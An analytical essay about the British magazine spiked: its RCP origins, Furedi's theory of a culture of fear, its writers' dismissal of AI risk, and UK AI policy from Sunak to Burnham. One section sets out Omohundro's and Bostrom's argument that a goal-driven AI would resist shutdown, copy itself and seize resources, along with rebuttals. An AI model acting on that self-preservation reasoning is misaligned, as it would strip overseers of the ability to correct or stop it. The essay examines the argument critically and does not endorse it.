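# spiked on artificial intelligence: a British magazine's case that fear of AI is elite panic

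## The magazine, its history and its outlook

spiked is a British online magazine of politics and culture with offices in London. Its writers defend free speech, economic growth and the judgement of ordinary voters, and they treat many of the fears that occupy governments as the overreactions of an anxious elite. They took that view of climate change, obesity and Covid-19 before they took it of artificial intelligence. Andrew Orlowski (2023), in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, wrote that London and Washington had come to fear a technology that "doesn't exist and may never exist". He was making the same complaint in December 2026: the standfirst of spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026) mocks the prime minister for wanting to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn't exist".

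In 2023, Orlowski was referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Most of the systems people use today, including those behind ChatGPT, are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

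Much of the public argument about that risk is between people who agree that very capable AI is coming but disagree about what to do. spiked's contributors dispute that it is coming. Their outlook is decades older than ChatGPT, so readers can check how well the same kinds of argument held up in earlier alarms.

### From the Revolutionary Communist Party to spiked

The magazine descends from the Revolutionary Communist Party (RCP), a small Trotskyist group of the 1980s. In *Who Are They?*, a London Review of Books essay, Jenny Turner (2010) traces the party to Frank Furedi, a Hungarian-born sociologist at the University of Kent. The International Socialists expelled him in 1973 for running a secret faction. After a second split he built his own party, which had some 400 members and perhaps 500 supporters by the mid-1980s.

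The party took odd positions for a communist group. In 1984 it withheld support from the striking miners because their union had held no national ballot. It favoured nuclear power and dismissed green concerns as "the politics of evasion". In *The Truth about the Aids Panic* (1987) it argued that HIV would never spread in rich countries beyond people who shared needles or had casual anal sex, and that Aids charities pretended otherwise because they liked interfering in private lives. Turner grants that the party was partly right, since Aids did not spread as first predicted, but she gives it little credit and suggests it was right by chance.

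Mick Hume, another RCP member, launched the monthly *Living Marxism* in November 1988. By 1990 Furedi, writing there as Frank Richards, was arguing that no working-class movement with its own political identity survived anywhere in the world. He wrote that the party's new task was to challenge "the myths perpetuated by the system", which a small minority could do. spiked's writers still dispute what respectable opinion takes for granted. The party dissolved in 1996 or 1997 (accounts differ), and Hume relaunched the magazine as *LM* in February 1997.

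The relaunch issue included "The Picture That Fooled the World", an article by the German journalist Thomas Deichmann. It attacked footage that the British broadcaster ITN had shot in 1992 at Trnopolje, a Bosnian Serb camp. The most famous image from the footage showed an emaciated Muslim man, Fikret Alić, behind barbed wire. Deichmann claimed that the wire surrounded the film crew, and that Trnopolje was a collection centre for refugees. ITN sued for libel, and in March 2000 a jury found against *LM*. The damages came to £375,000, and the magazine closed as a result.

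In *25 years of kicking against the pricks*, spiked's anniversary history, Tim Black (2025) remarks that defendants in English libel trials usually lose. The remark leaves out the evidence the court heard. David Campbell, then a geographer at Durham University, reviewed that evidence and concluded that Deichmann's key claims were wrong. He also noted that the defence chose not to cross-examine a Bosnian doctor who had been a prisoner in the camp. The group's suspicion of an accepted story failed a formal test of evidence in this case.

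Sources date spiked to 2000 or 2001. Black says it began in the spring of 2000, when *LM*'s supporters urged Hume to carry on and someone suggested a cheap website. Hume (2007), in *Mick Hume moves on*, gives January 2001, and spiked's support page also says 2001. The venture probably began in 2000 and regular publication in 2001. Hume edited the magazine until January 2007. His deputy, Brendan O'Neill, then edited it until September 2021, when he became chief political writer and Tom Slater became editor.

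Scholars and critics call the writers and bodies that grew out of the RCP and *Living Marxism* the "LM network". How organised it is remains in dispute. *Revealed* (2018), from the climate campaign site DeSmog, describes an "extensive clandestine group" that works through dozens of fronts, among them the Institute of Ideas, a think tank under Claire Fox that runs the annual Battle of Ideas festival. Turner accepts the name in a weaker sense. She found a loose circle of people, many of them old comrades, who broadly agree with one another, and she likened it to the literary "mafias" of Oxbridge or London. On the day she looked, she recognised six of the twelve authors on spiked's front page as *Living Marxism* regulars. *At the Battle of Ideas*, in the London Review of Books, reports that Fox and Furedi were still "front and centre" at the festival fifteen years after Turner's visit. All this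 is good evidence of shared ideas and long friendships, but much weaker evidence of central direction.

### Fear, precaution and low expectations

Hume had set out the magazine's outlook before spiked existed. In the preface to a 1996 RCP manifesto, which Turner quotes, Hume complained of "problem-mongering", a tendency to inflate dangers in every field, and of a culture that patronises people as "hapless, fragile victims". The introduction to the relaunched *LM* described an "age of low expectations" in which people could dismiss anything new as too risky.

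Furedi turned this complaint into a theory. In *Culture of Fear* (1997), he argued that Western societies had made safety their leading value at a time when most people lived longer and more secure lives than their grandparents had. He reasoned that growing danger could not explain the change, and attributed it to declining confidence in people's ability to cope. On this view, a fear is evidence about the people who hold it, whether or not the threat is real.

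In a 2009 article, *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi described how such fear becomes policy. Probabilistic thinking weighs the likelihood of a harm against the cost of prevention, while possibilistic thinking focuses on what could conceivably go wrong. Once officials decide that the likelihood is unknowable, they prepare for the worst case they can imagine, following the precautionary principle (act against a serious possible harm before it is proven). One of his examples was the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000.

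The millennium bug illustrates Furedi's theory but also a difficulty with it. Little broke on 1 January 2000, which is what one would expect whether the fear was empty or years of repair work had succeeded. The same doubt applies to the Aids pamphlet, since public campaigns may have helped to keep infections down. Harms without precedent pose a further problem. Nobody can estimate their probability from past cases, and waiting for such cases would mean ignoring every new danger until it had struck once. Furedi's account is persuasive about officials who stop asking how likely a harm is, but it is less helpful when that likelihood is in dispute.

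Turner also caught Furedi overstating a case in *Wasted*, his book on education. He cites a report that supposedly taught nursery staff to treat a toddler's "Yuck" at foreign food as a clue to racism. His notes listed only a BBC news story, but Turner looked up the report and found that it asks staff to distinguish "very clearly" between natural apprehension and prejudice.

spiked's positions before the AI debate follow the same line. Its writers opposed lockdown as a policy during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they described campaigns against obesity as state intrusion and "a war on the poor". They oppose Net Zero, the British target of cutting net greenhouse-gas emissions to zero, and Black accuses environmentalists of a "misanthropic view of humanity as a plague on the planet". In each case the magazine's writers see an elite that exaggerates a threat, thinks poorly of the public's ability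 to handle it, and restricts what people may do. Support for Brexit and free speech is the positive half of the argument, because voters and open debate are supposed to correct the experts. Slater, in Black's history, calls democracy the great defence against "the hysteria of the elites". The slogan on the site is "humanity is underrated".

### Politics and money

spiked is hard to classify. Most specialist scholars put it on the libertarian right; the historian Evan Smith writes of its "right-libertarian and iconoclastic style". Heft and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Breitbart*, a comparison of right-wing news sites in six countries, counted it among those with radical left roots that now attack the establishment from the right. The media scholar Jean Burgess and the conservative writer James Bowman have both called it left-libertarian, and O'Neill described himself in 2019 as a Marxist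 libertarian. Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge the magazine by its origins and self-description or by its current positions and allies. Jones, in *Culture war ‘Marxism’*, describes its politics as close to libertarianism, with a loosely Marxist idea of class, "a passion for futuristic technology" and a strong contrarian streak. That passion makes the magazine's scorn for AI more interesting, because a general dislike of machines can't explain it.

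The allies include people with real power. Jones, who works in Labour politics, follows the career of Munira Mirza, a former RCP member and spiked contributor. Mirza took her doctorate under Furedi and ran Boris Johnson's Downing Street policy unit until February 2022. Fox won a seat in the European Parliament for the Brexit Party in 2019 and received a peerage in 2020. Jones disclaims any "grand conspiracy", and these careers do not prove one, but they make it harder to see the magazine as an outsider to the elite.

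Slater (2024), in *Green cranks are going after spiked*, wrote that reader donations made up 70 per cent of the magazine's revenue, that the vast majority of regular supporters gave £5 a month, and that it had six full-time staff. Its disputed funding came from the Charles Koch Foundation, the charity of an American oil billionaire who has funded libertarian causes and groups that oppose climate policy. In December 2018 DeSmog and the Guardian columnist George Monbiot revealed that the foundation had given grants to Spiked US, the magazine's American sister charity. Viv Regan, the managing editor, confirmed that the grants totalled $300,000, with $170,000 in 2016 for a campus debating tour on free speech and $130,000 in 2018 for four more events.

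In *You Want It Darker?*, Monbiot (2018) argued against the magazine that the event videos he watched appeared to credit a different organisation, the Institute for Humane Studies, and that David Koch had once said the family withdrew money from recipients who strayed from its intentions. DeSmog went further and inferred from the British company's accounts that almost all of spiked's resources came from America. The accounts do not support this, because the figures DeSmog cites (£11,439 in 2016 and £8,651 in 2017) are shareholders' funds, which measure what a company owns after its debts, not its income.

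In *The New McCarthyism is ruining public life*, O'Neill (2018) published Monbiot's questions and Regan's answers in full. He replied that spiked's contributors write for free, and that critics hunt for hidden paymasters because they cannot accept that people mean what they say. He has the stronger case on where the views came from, since the RCP was attacking green politics in the 1980s, long before any known grant. His essay does not answer the separate question of disclosure. His argument that the source of a writer's money does not count against the writer's beliefs also applies to people who warn about AI, though he did not have them in mind.

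### Moral panic, and who writes about AI

A moral panic is a public alarm out of proportion to the threat, one that usually casts a group or thing as the villain. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the idea its standard form in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the outcry over fights between mods and rockers at English seaside resorts. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in *Moral Panics* (1994), proposed five criteria:

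- **Concern:** people show a raised level of worry about some group or behaviour.
- **Hostility:** they come to see those responsible as an enemy.
- **Consensus:** a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real.
- **Disproportion:** the worry exceeds the actual harm.
- **Volatility:** the alarm flares up suddenly and tends to fade.

The charge of panic depends mostly on showing that the fear is disproportionate, which is the hardest criterion to establish for AI because it requires an independent estimate of the threat. Fear of AI has so far fitted the criterion of volatility poorly. Orlowski (2022) was already objecting to the excitement in *We need to calm down about artificial intelligence* in December 2022, and there was still alarm for him to object to four years later.

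spiked uses the language of panic more loosely than sociologists do. The RCP called the response to Aids a "panic", and a spiked headline on climate reads "Don't panic – the end is not nigh". Slater uses "hysteria" of elites in general, and Patrick Hayes uses a form of the word in the title of his spiked article *Why eco-hysterics are gunning for data centres* (2026). In *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023), Norman Lewis wrote of "a whole heap of doom-mongering" in the week that a San Francisco charity published its statement on the risk of extinction. spiked uses these words to say that the rulers themselves are panicking. Goode and Ben-Yehuda discuss a different theory, in which elites stir up a panic to distract the public from other troubles. A writer who claims both that elites have frightened themselves and that they are distracting the public needs evidence for each claim.

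Lewis and Orlowski wrote most of the AI articles that matter here. Lewis is closer to Furedi's themes. In his 2023 essay he finds "a degraded view of humanity" in the fear of AI, and according to the summary of his *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (spiked, 2026), even the most advanced models do not think or reason as humans do. He is also one of five contributors to *Five Critical Essays on artificial intelligence* (McCullagh, Follows and colleagues, 2025). Orlowski, who was a weekly columnist at the Telegraph when he wrote his 2022 piece, concentrates on the industry and on Westminster. Headlines on his spiked page include "Why 'artificial intelligence' keeps getting dumber" (May 2024) and "2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts" (January 2026).

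Other contributors have written about narrower subjects. James Dixon argued in *There is no such thing as an AI ‘artist’* (2026) that machine-made poems and images only imitate human creativity, and Lauren Smith wrote in September 2025 that an "AI girlfriend" from the chatbot Grok "degrades our humanity". Articles on AI by Slater, O'Neill or Furedi are hard to find. The magazine's case on AI therefore rests largely on two writers, who apply a general outlook that its editors and Furedi developed on other subjects.

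## The argument that fear of AI shows a low view of people

On 4 June 2023 spiked published the long read in which Lewis applied Furedi's theory of fear to artificial intelligence. He argued that the alarm then spreading among scientists and politicians had "little to do with the technology itself" and came from an elite that had stopped believing people could shape their own future. He was responding to two public appeals from that spring, and his argument depends a good deal on how he read them.

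### The open letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that works on threats to human survival. In its open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It complained of an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their makers could not reliably control. It wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Besides replacement by machines, the institute worried about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs. Nine days later, in the institute's newsletter, Akhil (2023) added bias, autonomous weapons and damage to the environment in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*.

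The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, followed on 30 May with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the charity's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

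Lewis attributes the March letter to "50 generative AI scientists", among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Neither man is an AI scientist, and the number is far too low, which makes a broad petition look like the work of a small group. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, a month before Lewis wrote, and 31,810 by 2026.

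Lewis makes a more damaging mistake when he says the experts believe chatbots may become sentient. Neither appeal mentions sentience or consciousness, and the institute had already explained in 2022 that the danger lay in AI's "competence" and not in its "potential malevolence or consciousness". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's signatories, quotes that passage.

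### How Lewis reasons

Lewis does not number his steps, but they run as follows:

1. Experts who fear AI credit machines with agency. They expect software to develop its own judgement and will.
2. This is technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society by its own logic, whatever people choose.
3. Determinists have history backwards. Technologies flourish only when people adopt them and adapt them to their needs.
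4. The fear therefore has its source in the elites, who see machines as agents and people as passive objects.
5. Laws and pauses that rest on this fear hold progress back, and they keep people within limits that AI could help them to pass.

Lewis supports the argument with a remark by Karl Marx, who thought that people who cook their food and use cutlery feel a different hunger from people who tear at uncooked meat with their hands. He uses it to show that people develop new needs as they take up new tools, so technology never acts on a passive society. The remark can also be used against the argument, because if cooking and cutlery changed hunger itself, tools can change their users in ways that nobody chose.

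In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt attacked behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains conduct as a response to stimuli. She worried more that such theories "could become true" than that they were wrong, because bureaucracies were learning to manage people as objects. Lewis applies this warning to AI, arguing that rulers who think people are helpless will write rules that make them helpless.

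Lewis contrasts the present with the Soviet novelist Vasily Grossman, quoting a passage from *Life and Fate* about an "electronic machine" that will one day compose melodies, write poems and recall "feelings of pity for a sick puppy". Lewis reasons that if Grossman could imagine that after Stalingrad, today's gloom must reflect a loss of nerve and not the harshness of the times. He says Grossman wrote the book "from the trenches" and dates it to 1959, but the National Library of Israel's *From Treblinka to Stalingrad* gives 1960 as the year Grossman finished it. Lewis also leaves out the end of the passage, where Grossman adds that the whole surface of the earth would be too small for a machine that could reproduce one ordinary person, and then recalls that fascism killed tens of millions of such people. Grossman honours the person far more than the machine here, so the passage suits Lewis's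 humanism better than his hopes for technology.

Lewis admits that Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* had already shown, in the 1920s, robots turning on people or tyrannising them. He calls them exceptions in a more confident age, but he gives only Grossman as evidence of the rule.

### Whether the fearful are determinists

Some of the people Lewis quotes do talk like determinists, who think nobody's choices would make a difference. Hinton told the Financial Times that humanity might be "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", which leaves little room for anyone to decide otherwise. But warning about a technology does not make someone a determinist. An engineer who warns that a badly built dam will flood a valley assumes that somebody could build it better.

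The March letter resembles the engineer's warning. Its signatories said that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and they cited human cloning and eugenics as things society had already halted. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed. The condition of public support would give the public a veto, which campaigners would be unlikely to offer if they regarded the public as passive.

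Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote their paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the March letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21, so the answers cannot represent all the signatories. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Many respondents blamed competition, because a firm that would like to slow down cannot trust its rivals to do the same. This is perhaps a kind of fatalism about markets, but it concerns what people do to one another, and several signatories hoped that regulators would step in.

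Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, signed the May statement although he did not believe that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he had read the statement as placing AI among the risks that deserve serious effort but not panic. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He also quoted his 2018 book, which called fear of AI "a mirror of our own society", a view close to Lewis's. His case weakens Lewis's portrait of the signatories. It also weakens the statement, because readers cannot tell how many other signatories accepted its central claim.

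It is also hard to call the fear "elite" when 61 per cent of Americans said, in a poll cited by the Center for AI Safety, that AI threatens humanity's future. One poll question does not show how worried people are, and press coverage of the March letter may have added to their worry. Still, a magazine that trusts ordinary voters over experts needs to explain why so many voters agreed with the experts here.

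### Motives and truth

Even if Lewis is right that a loss of faith in humanity inclines educated people to expect the worst, they could still be right about AI. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of its origin. These fears have to be checked against the evidence, just as a doctor has to examine a hypochondriac to find out whether he has cancer.

A narrower argument, about the signatures on the May statement, would be stronger. The statement gives no reasons, so if it persuades readers, it does so through the eminence of its signatories. If those people would have feared AI whatever the evidence, their agreement is poor evidence of danger, and readers should set the signatures aside and look at the arguments. But Lewis would have to show that evidence played no part in their fear. Hinton, for one, gave the technical reason that he had come to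 think digital intelligence was probably "much better" than the biological kind. Lewis replies that this is "absolute nonsense" about human intelligence and returns to his account of modern culture.

Calling the fear panic also requires an estimate of the threat, which Lewis does not give. He comes closest when he claims that ChatGPT cannot understand a word it produces. Even if that was true of ChatGPT in 2023, it does not address the future systems that the Center for AI Safety was warning about.

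Calling the danger unlikely is not enough either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, which most governments would spend money to avoid. Furedi would probably reply that nobody can know whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. That is a fair objection to anyone who gives a precise probability of extinction, but it also means Lewis cannot show that the fear is excessive.

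### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Lewis raises one question about the danger itself. He asks why a superhuman intelligence would want to destroy us rather than aim to surpass human civilisation. The standard reply is that it could destroy us without wanting to. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and published the transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

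Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It chooses whichever action it predicts will best serve that goal. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so preventing the unplugging serves the goal. So does obtaining more computing power and energy, which would improve its play. Harm to other people doesn't count against an action unless the designers included those people's interests in the goal. Omohundro predicted that a sufficiently capable robot of this kind would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all without malice or fear of death. He reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the logic.

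The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, make success more likely for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi, and it would be dangerous if it predicted that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

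Bostrom began the paper by warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of describing a machine as if it had a human mind. He even disliked Omohundro's word "drives", because it suggests an inner urge. The warning applies to Lewis, who accuses the experts of treating machines as people but himself assumes that a superior intelligence would admire civilisation and try to improve on it.

The best objection to instrumental convergence is that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Beyond the usefulness of power, the case for catastrophe also requires agents so indifferent to everything else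 that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorem establishes this.

He adds that modern language models learn a good deal about morality from their training text. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave moral reasons. This is thin evidence, since an answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) will do when working alone.

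Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by giving it random preferences among the possible outcomes, and he measures power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one situation offers every option of another and more, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose it, and to that extent power is a convergent goal.

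Many situations, however, cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two kinds of control to choose from. It can rule out one outcome and face equal odds of the other three, or it can raise one outcome's probability to a half and leave each of the others at a sixth. If the agent dislikes only one outcome, it should rule that one out, which guarantees a good result, whereas boosting another would give five chances in six. An agent that likes only one outcome should boost it, for a chance of a half instead of a third. Neither kind of control is simply more power, so a forecaster has to know something about the agent's goals.

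Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Most such agents would be tempted to seek it unless the drawbacks were very large or they could already expect to do well without it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds that random desires produce only biases, such as a tendency to leave less to chance. The disagreement is therefore about how training shapes an agent's goals and how much power comes within its reach. What people who warn about AI think of humanity doesn't settle either question.

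### Human choice without the hostility to regulation

Lewis believes that society shapes technology, yet he sees legislation, one of the main ways it does so, as "shackling us to a culture of low expectations". A week after Lewis's article appeared, the Observer columnist Kenan Malik started from almost the same diagnosis but avoided this problem.

Malik (2023), in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, begins with the case of Randal Quran Reid, a young black man. Police in Georgia arrested him in November 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The warrants were based on a false facial-recognition match, and Reid spent six days in jail. Malik blames the people who built the software, bought it and accepted its result without question. He calls blaming machines for human decisions "moral outsourcing", a phrase he takes from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury.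 Like Lewis, he thinks people have come to see the machine as the agent and themselves as its victims, and he calls the talk of extinction "fantasy fears".

Malik differs from Lewis on what to do. He objects to regulation that authorities impose from above to protect people from machines, but he wants regulation through which people "collectively shape our relationship to AI". Such regulation would be an exercise of the human agency that Lewis says the elites have forgotten. Malik's approach also draws attention to harms that had already happened, such as Reid's arrest, which Lewis does not discuss.

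Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a similar argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement. They argued that people who misuse AI will do serious harm long before any rogue system could, and that the executives who had signed the statement were proposing rules that would entrench their own power. But they did not dismiss extreme risks, and they endorsed the precautionary principle that Furedi rejects. Because they thought people could collectively control the future of AI, they asked whether there was anywhere "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". Lewis also has faith in human agency, but he never considers that people might use it to decide against building these systems.

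## The argument that a small movement captured government

Lewis traced the fear of AI to a cultural mood, while Orlowski, in his article of 28 December 2023, traced it to particular people and their money, which makes his argument easier to check. He wrote that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and that followers of "cranky, esoteric fringe ideologies" had persuaded British politicians that killer computers were on the way.

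### The case for capture

By Orlowski's count, the British government's AI strategy of September 2021 gave existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages. He writes that the government "sensibly concluded" that AI was not very likely to harm anyone. Two years later, Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Orlowski doubts that AI had made much progress in between, so he looks for another cause for the change in policy.

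Orlowski starts with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and a large funder of work on AI risk. Its donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom a New York jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Orlowski puts their spending at about $500 million. He argues that the money bought respectability through bodies such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, and that "tech-bro advisers" brought the ideas into Whitehall.

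Orlowski argues that status also helped the belief spread. He calls it "QAnon for posh people", after the American conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump battles a secret ring of child abusers. In both cases, he says, people compete to add wilder chapters to a shared story, but fear of AI raises their social standing. One of his examples is Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP who asked witnesses from BT, Microsoft and Google how anyone could stop a self-replicating algorithm "short of pulling every server out of the wall". Orlowski mocks the idea of a machine that can copy itself endlessly but cannot survive without a plug. The joke misses her point, because once a program has spread to many servers, someone has to find and unplug all of them.

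He takes his name for the movement from two critics on the left. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- transhumanism, the project of improving human bodies and minds through technology
- extropianism, an early libertarian version of transhumanism
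- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines will improve themselves beyond human understanding
- cosmism, the hope of spreading intelligence through space
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, much of it about AI
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority

Torres and Gebru argue that these ideas share members, donors and roots in eugenics, and that they drive the race to build AGI. Orlowski repeats their account of how the ideas are related but leaves out the politics. Gebru wants tighter regulation of AI companies, a cause spiked does not share. The label can't explain why a government chose one policy over another, because it covers both people who are racing to build AGI and people who would ban it. Orlowski partly concedes how broad it is when he describes two camps that are both certain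 that AGI is coming.

### What the Sunak government wrote and did

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National AI Strategy* (2021) has four paragraphs on long-term risk, and more on AGI near the front. Orlowski miscounts the paragraphs, but more importantly, the conclusion he reports does not appear in either passage. Ministers wrote that they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, and that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They promised to work with security officials and researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. Orlowski is right about their priorities, though. Their "first focus" was on existing systems, and they noted that AI's promises had stayed "about 20 years away" since the 1950s.

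People close to the movement Orlowski blames welcomed this document. When it came out, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said in a joint statement that they were "delighted" by the commitment on catastrophic risks and offered their help. Officials in Whitehall were evidently listening to a few academics before ChatGPT existed. This supports Orlowski's claim of influence but undermines his account of a sensible government that panicked within two years.

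He also quotes Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Rishi Sunak and chaired the research agency ARIA, as warning in 2023 that there were "two years to save the world". That phrase was newspaper shorthand for a television interview in which Clifford said that models expected within two years could help to kill many people, though not everyone. Clifford also said that nobody really knew, and that two years was at the extreme end of the forecasts.

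In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) placed the loss of human control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over it and added, "I don't want to be alarmist." He said some experts thought it would never happen. Orlowski writes that Sunak compared the threat to pandemics and nuclear war, but in this speech Sunak was quoting the extinction statement. He chose "not to rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He announced an institute to test new models and £100 million for using AI against incurable diseases. He also confirmed plans for a supercomputer costing almost a billion pounds.

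Sunak's reassurances do not fully answer the complaint. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, a Spectator article published the same day, thought "Dr Doom" a fitting nickname at certain points in the speech. Sunak argued that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", their consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act. Furedi would recognise this as almost pure possibilistic thinking. Sunak's proposal to test models was more sensible than his reasoning, because finding out what models can do is how a government would begin to replace a worst case with an estimate.

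The Bletchley summit produced less than its admirers or Orlowski implied. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They accepted no binding limits and created no regulator. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the commitment was voluntary. The summit also commissioned a scientific report, which Bengio chaired.

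Orlowski takes the $500 million figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm, who used it to describe the growth of the AI safety field as a whole. It does not measure spending on persuading British ministers, and Orlowski gives no breakdown. Years of grants also cannot explain why the change came within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sunak's stated reason for acting was that "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were issuing warnings themselves.

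A movement that had captured the government would probably also have got the policies it wanted. This one got a testing institute but not a pause or a licensing scheme, and three years later Britain still had no law on the most advanced models. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty. The evidence suggests that the movement had access and some influence, as many lobbies do, but it falls well short of showing capture.

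### Burnham and the "tipping point"

Orlowski returned to the subject in spiked on 3 December 2026, writing that the science fiction of 2023 had become Britain's "default policy position on AI". He criticised Andy Burnham, prime minister since the summer, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who had both warned of a "tipping point" after which AI would advance beyond human control.

He compares them with climate campaigners. In his view, the phrase "tipping point" came from groups such as Extinction Rebellion and is used in the same way, to justify emergency action that "bypasses conventional economic, social and political debates". He says both causes appeal to politicians' vanity by offering them an international apparatus to lead. He argues that UN climate conferences have created "armies of globe-trotting activists and bureaucrats", and he expects the same for AI.

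Burnham had spoken on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the committee of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed four guardrails:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
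2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants other governments to agree to a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had already added £500 million for cyber defence, testing advanced models and protecting public services.

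*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the exchange, published by one of the questioners. Burnham told the MPs he did not mean "to alarm anybody, or to create a sense that all is doom", and he read aloud from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had founded as the AI Safety Institute. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), who identify themselves as the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, thought that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but they "remain highly uncertain". They also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

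Burnham expressed less uncertainty to the public than the directors had. In the written statement his office released that day, he declared that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without their qualification. This omission is a fair point for Orlowski, and a stronger one than the origin of the phrase. The political scientist Morton Grodzins was writing about tipping points in racially changing neighbourhoods in the 1950s. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank unsympathetic to green campaigners, used the phrase in the title of its own paper on AGI, which recommended biosecurity measures and trials of a negative income tax in case AI destroyed jobs.

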